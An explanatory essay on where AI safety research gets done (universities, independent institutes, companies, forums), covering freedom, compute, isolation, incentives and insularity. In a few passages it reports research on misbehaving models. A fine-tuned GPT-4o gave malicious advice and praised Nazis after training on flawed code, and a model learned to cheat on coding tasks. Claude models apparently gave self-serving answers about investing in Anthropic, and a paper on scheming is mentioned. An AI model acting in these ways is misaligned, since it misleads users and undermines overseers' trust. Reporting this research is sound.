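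Krueger tried to give his own students this kind of freedom. According to *David Krueger on AI Alignment in Academia and Coordination* (2023), he had no fixed agenda for his group and wanted his seven doctoral students to drive their own research. He looked for people who understood machine learning and cared about the problem, then brought them together to see what would happen. He was within two years of starting a tenure-track job, when the pressure to produce papers should already have been strong. This is Krueger's own account, and his students might describe the group differently.

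Other students have much less choice. The former student in Germany warned that professors sometimes hire a student for a project that a grant has already defined. Even a supervisor who doesn't micromanage can end a good idea by disliking it. Still, the former student thought a doctorate offered more freedom than most jobs. Doctoral students can try their own ideas, watch them fail and gradually learn which problems are worth attempting. The former student doubted that anyone learns this from a boss who assigns the work.

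Money from someone else's grant can also protect a researcher. A scientist who spent 23 years in academic psychology and neuroscience decided at the start not to chase publications, and said the work would have been "insanely frustrating" without a lab's funding. Someone else in the lab presumably had to win the grants.

*How to do a PhD in AI Safety* advises students to keep their own research agenda and watch out for academic incentive traps. Students who can't do this still have other options. *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* (2024) points out that they can quit if something better comes up, visit other laboratories, or work from a city with many safety researchers. The student in Germany had planned from the start to reconsider the doctorate partway through. By then, the student was unhappy and unproductive, no longer believed in the work, and left.

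Although Gleave had founded FAR.AI, an independent institute, he argues in *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD* (2024) that a doctorate should be the default for people who want to lead research. He thinks independent research and engineering jobs usually prepare them much less well. One reader offered to bet that companies would train many more alignment researchers than universities would. Another mostly agreed with Gleave but worried that academics willing to supervise alignment students kept leaving for industry.

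### Experiments out of reach

The former student in Germany regularly dropped ideas for lack of computing power. Academics can often show that a method works on a small model, but then someone with a larger budget has to be interested enough to try it at scale. Benchmarks, attempts to break a model's safeguards and studies of its internal workings need less computing power. Reviewers also find benchmarks easy to judge, so a student may build one to satisfy reviewers, because of a small budget, or both.

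Krueger's group at Cambridge had fewer than two GPUs (the processors researchers use to train AI models) per member, and none of the most advanced ones. According to the grant record *David Krueger*, a philanthropic fund awarded him $200,000 for computing in February 2021. By paying for computing, a donor can widen the range of problems university researchers can work on without telling them what to study.

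Krueger told Transformer that many researchers feel they have to join a company to work on the most advanced models. But some company employees say they have little more access than academics. Company employees may also have more choice over their work than outsiders assume. One person with knowledge of Google DeepMind said it is mostly false that leadership directs the large group projects there.

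Owain Evans has faced similar limits at an independent institute. He worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and now runs Truthful AI, a nonprofit in Berkeley. He is also affiliated with UC Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI.

His team discovered an effect called emergent misalignment. They further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on examples in which an assistant wrote code with hidden security flaws. The model then began to give malicious advice and praise Nazis, though nothing in the new training mentioned either. The effect went away when the team removed the flaws from the code, and mostly went away when the user in the examples had asked for flawed code for a computer security class. Researchers at Anthropic later found a similar effect in more realistic conditions, when a model learned to cheat on coding tasks.

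In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, Evans said it was worth exploring whether training a model on a narrow kind of good behavior could make it better in general. But he said this was harder for his team to study because they lacked the tools that leading companies use in the later stages of training. An independent institute may therefore have to leave much of a problem to a company, even if its director considers the problem important.

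For another project, his team needed only models that anyone could use. They asked Anthropic's Claude models how likely the AI bubble was to burst. The models tended to give a lower probability if the user was considering investing in Anthropic, but not if the user was considering Google or OpenAI. Anthropic's own researchers could run the same test, but they would be reporting an awkward result about their employer's main product.

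### Isolation and feedback

Many complaints about independent research come from people who live on personal grants and belong to no institute. One interviewee in *Interviews on Improving the AI Safety Pipeline* connects newcomers with colleagues and mentors, and meets about two new people a week. Newcomers are reluctant to approach mentors themselves because rejection hurts. When he suggested they apply for a grant, they always put it off, so he now suggests they just write a draft.

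But doctoral students can be isolated too. The former student in Germany described people working alone, perhaps meeting once a week with a supervisor who might not know the subject. They could wait months for any positive feedback, then have a paper rejected for a bad reason. The student thought staff at nonprofits and companies usually see their managers more often and learn from a team, but that a great mentor matters more than the type of organization. The student also called independent research a very risky path on which most people struggle.

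Institute staff and researchers living on personal grants are in quite different positions, even though both work outside universities. A postdoc who wants regular criticism of his work might be better off at a well-run institute than at a university, and a personal grant might be his worst option.

### Pleasing donors and forum readers

The MIT student thought researchers had a better option than fitting into an existing institution. A researcher with a good idea could ask an altruistic donor for money, find collaborators and, if the work went well, start an organization. The donor would also want to solve the problem, so the student thought universities and companies looked badly misaligned by comparison.

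Gleave agreed that such donors were somewhat better, but thought the difference was smaller, since independent researchers also have to show their donors publications or other signs of progress. He thought people in effective altruism mostly played fair, whereas academics sometimes wrote papers to dodge reviewers' criticisms, or even colluded in peer review. But he wouldn't want to build a system that relied on everyone's good intentions.

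Researchers who publish on forums also have an audience to please. On LessWrong, a website where much alignment work first appears, readers vote on posts. Byrnes reported spending about a month of full-time work on two posts about social status, which scored 71 and 36 points. Three posts that took him a few hours each scored 57, 60 and 121. Five posts are a small sample, but Byrnes said that this was the usual pattern, because a month's work tends to produce boring technical detail.

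He recommends ignoring the votes. He thinks a better test is whether he would once have learned a lot from the post, or whether it advances a long project he cares about. Ignoring votes is easier for an established researcher than for a newcomer who hopes a popular post will lead to a job.

The scientist with 23 years in psychology and neuroscience saw votes more favorably. In academia, criticizing a prominent theory makes enemies and earns little credit, but a public score could reward a useful criticism of any length if the voters were experts. Another forum user feared that a growing field without agreed standards would reward new terminology, impressive but useless mathematics and winning insiders' approval. That user hoped that concern about AI would keep most people in the field from publishing only for their careers.

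### Moving from research to advocacy

According to Mattila's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, Krueger spent six months helping to establish the UK's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, and left in early 2024. He then became a professor at the University of Montreal and in 2025 founded Evitable, a nonprofit that informs and organizes the public about large-scale risks from AI. In November 2025, he announced that Evitable was hiring.

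On the podcast For Humanity, he explained how he went from researcher to public advocate and why research alone wouldn't be enough. In January 2023 he already doubted that technical work could make AI safe enough, and thought people would need to agree not to build some systems. Even in 2021, one of his reasons for choosing a university was that it would give him a better position for advocacy. He reached much the same conclusion about research as MIRI's leaders, but his students didn't have to change their topics because of it.

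David Bau, who studies the inner workings of AI models at Northeastern University, wrote that industry exists to give customers something of value, whereas universities exist to give students and society a sense of purpose (Bau, 2025). A professor who believes this might stay at a university even if an institute offered more freedom and a longer contract.

### The 2020 estimate

Researchers also disagree about how much useful work comes out of each setting. In 2020 Gavin Leech tried to estimate how much academics outside effective altruism contributed to alignment, often without meaning to. He put the number of academics working on AI at 84,000 to 103,000, then estimated the relevant share of their work:

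(C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

C is the share of AI work that aims to make systems more capable, and S is the share on short-term safety. CS is the share of capabilities work that also helps short-term safety, and SL is the share of short-term safety work that also helps with the long-term problem. Leech then counted each unit of this academic work as 80 percent less effective than work aimed directly at AGI.

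An example with invented shares shows how the method works. Suppose C is 90 percent, S is 2 percent, CS is 5 percent and SL is 10 percent. The relevant share is then

(0.9 × 0.05 × 0.1) + (0.02 × 0.1) = 0.0065

or 0.65 percent. For 90,000 academics this is equivalent to 585 people, or 117 after the discount. Leech cited a review of safety research in 2019 that covered about 110 researchers, most of them in or close to effective altruism. The two groups would then contribute about the same amount. Leech's own conclusion was that the academic contribution was at least of the same order as that of effective altruism.

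A critic gave this conclusion roughly a 30 percent chance of being about right. The critic guessed that effective altruists did something like 70 percent of the work, weighted by value, because the core problems probably need people who are deliberately trying to solve them. In the example, if 110 people do 70 percent of the work, academics do the equivalent of 47 people's work. Reducing 585 to 47 requires a 92 percent discount.

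Another commenter wondered how much less useful work becomes when the researcher doesn't know why it might matter. The commenter thought the loss might be only 10 percent, but wouldn't have been very surprised by 98 percent. The academics in the example would contribute as much as 527 people if the loss were 10 percent, and as much as 12 if it were 98 percent.

Leech asked for any productivity measure that could replace his headcounts. The critic pointed out that Leech had found nine academic contributions over two decades, but rated two contributions from effective altruists in 2019 alone as more significant. Leech answered that the nine were only examples he had happened across. He later wrote that he thought his numbers were wrong but his argument was sound.

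In this exchange, Leech and his critic mainly disagreed about whether researchers have to be thinking about alignment to make progress on it. They weren't comparing universities with independent institutes, though people sometimes cite the exchange that way. Leech guessed that perhaps a third of the work he credited to effective altruism took place at universities, and he left that work out of the academic total. If the critic was right about the 70 percent, and value was spread evenly, about 23 of those 70 percentage points came from universities. If the other 30 points were all academic, universities would account for just over half of the total.

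Leech expected academia to do more safety research and perhaps eventually to dwarf the contribution of effective altruism. The Amsterdam student made a similar prediction in 2023, after one faculty member there began planning a course and four others began to learn about the subject. Commenters on the student's post expected academics to favor short-term problems. One thought academia is so big that some of its work might still turn out to be critical, even if that was only 0.05 percent, or five papers in 10,000.

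A later reader asked how the predictions had turned out and got no answer. Academic interest has grown, as the many applications to the Alignment Project suggest. Training outside universities has grown too. MATS, a program that pairs early-career researchers with mentors, received about 20 times as many applications in late 2025 as three years earlier, according to Transformer. According to MATS's *Owain Evans*, Evans has mentored more than 30 junior researchers through MATS and other programs. They probably spent much less time with him than a doctorate takes. Neither kind of growth shows which setting now produces more of the valuable work.

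### A small circle

Transformer argues that safety researchers have escaped some of academia's problems but lost some of its protections. Many live and work in the San Francisco Bay Area or London, share a few funders and discuss their work on the same websites. Alex Altair of Dovetail told Transformer that it is much easier to work with people he already knows, because he has to vet strangers first.

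This makes it harder to tell who sets the agenda. A researcher who is completely free to choose a problem may still choose the one all her friends are working on, without any director or donor telling her to.

Transformer's main example is the enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called it misguided and blamed the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Some academics who study language processing complained that newcomers ignored established conferences and rediscovered old methods. But universities also took up the subject, and in a 2024 paper Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe joked about why: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza."

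Transformer also quotes a paper about scheming, in which an AI system pursues hidden aims. The paper compares studies of scheming with 1970s attempts to teach apes language, when hopeful researchers read too much into the animals' behavior. It treats scheming as a serious danger but raises the concern that a small, close group of researchers with similar expectations will make the same mistake.

Some safety researchers avoid academic venues for practical reasons. They told Krueger that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they didn't know how to write papers for machine learning venues, or that they were too busy. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deception, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he compared to three years in other fields.

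The insularity argument is strongest where errors are hard to spot, as in conceptual work or judging an AI system's motives, and weaker for experiments that outsiders can repeat. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic both followed up Evans's work on emergent misalignment and found the effect in other models, which was a harder test than typical peer review. But both companies belong to the same social world, so their staff might share a mistaken interpretation even when the measurements are right.

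Academics have their own social circles, and machine learning researchers now rely on preprints and social media as well as conferences. But a doctoral student in a large department will at least meet people who don't think AI is about to transform the world. Transformer relies on funding from Coefficient Giving, like much of the community it is criticizing. This makes its criticism a little more credible, but it also shows how hard it is to find an observer outside that community.

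### Who writes and who stays silent

Personal accounts show what can happen in a setting, but not how often. Suppose 20 of 100 doctoral students quit, and 10 percent of those who quit write about their experience, compared with 1 percent of those who stay. On average, about 71 percent of the accounts would come from people who quit. Accounts of successful professors are biased in the opposite direction. When one researcher collected the habits of successful professors as advice for people in AI safety, a critic pointed out that many others do the same things and never get tenure.

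For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. He asked mainly how AI might develop, what could go wrong and what the safety community should do, and he changed the questions as he went along. He found more opposition to the community's standard views than he had expected, so public discussion may make the field look more united than it is. But 17 experts are too few to show how common an experience is, and McLean wasn't trying to compare employers. A good survey of the whole field would help. To compare employers, it would have to include people who had left the field and report its response rate.

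Many of these accounts also come from the same few people, so someone who reads half a dozen may have heard from only two. Gleave defended the value of doctorates when he was a student, recommended them as the head of an institute and spoke to Transformer about the limits of academic computer science. Krueger has written about his job, given interviews about it and criticized the forums.

Most detailed accounts of independent institutes come from people who run or represent them, as with Evans and MIRI's leaders. The Future of Humanity Institute is a partial exception, since the fullest account comes from a long-serving researcher, but he wrote it as the institute closed. Junior staff have more to lose by speaking openly. A researcher who thinks the director has chosen the wrong problem may soon need a reference from that director or a grant from the institute's donor. Transformer's source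 on publication review at OpenAI asked for anonymity even after leaving the company.
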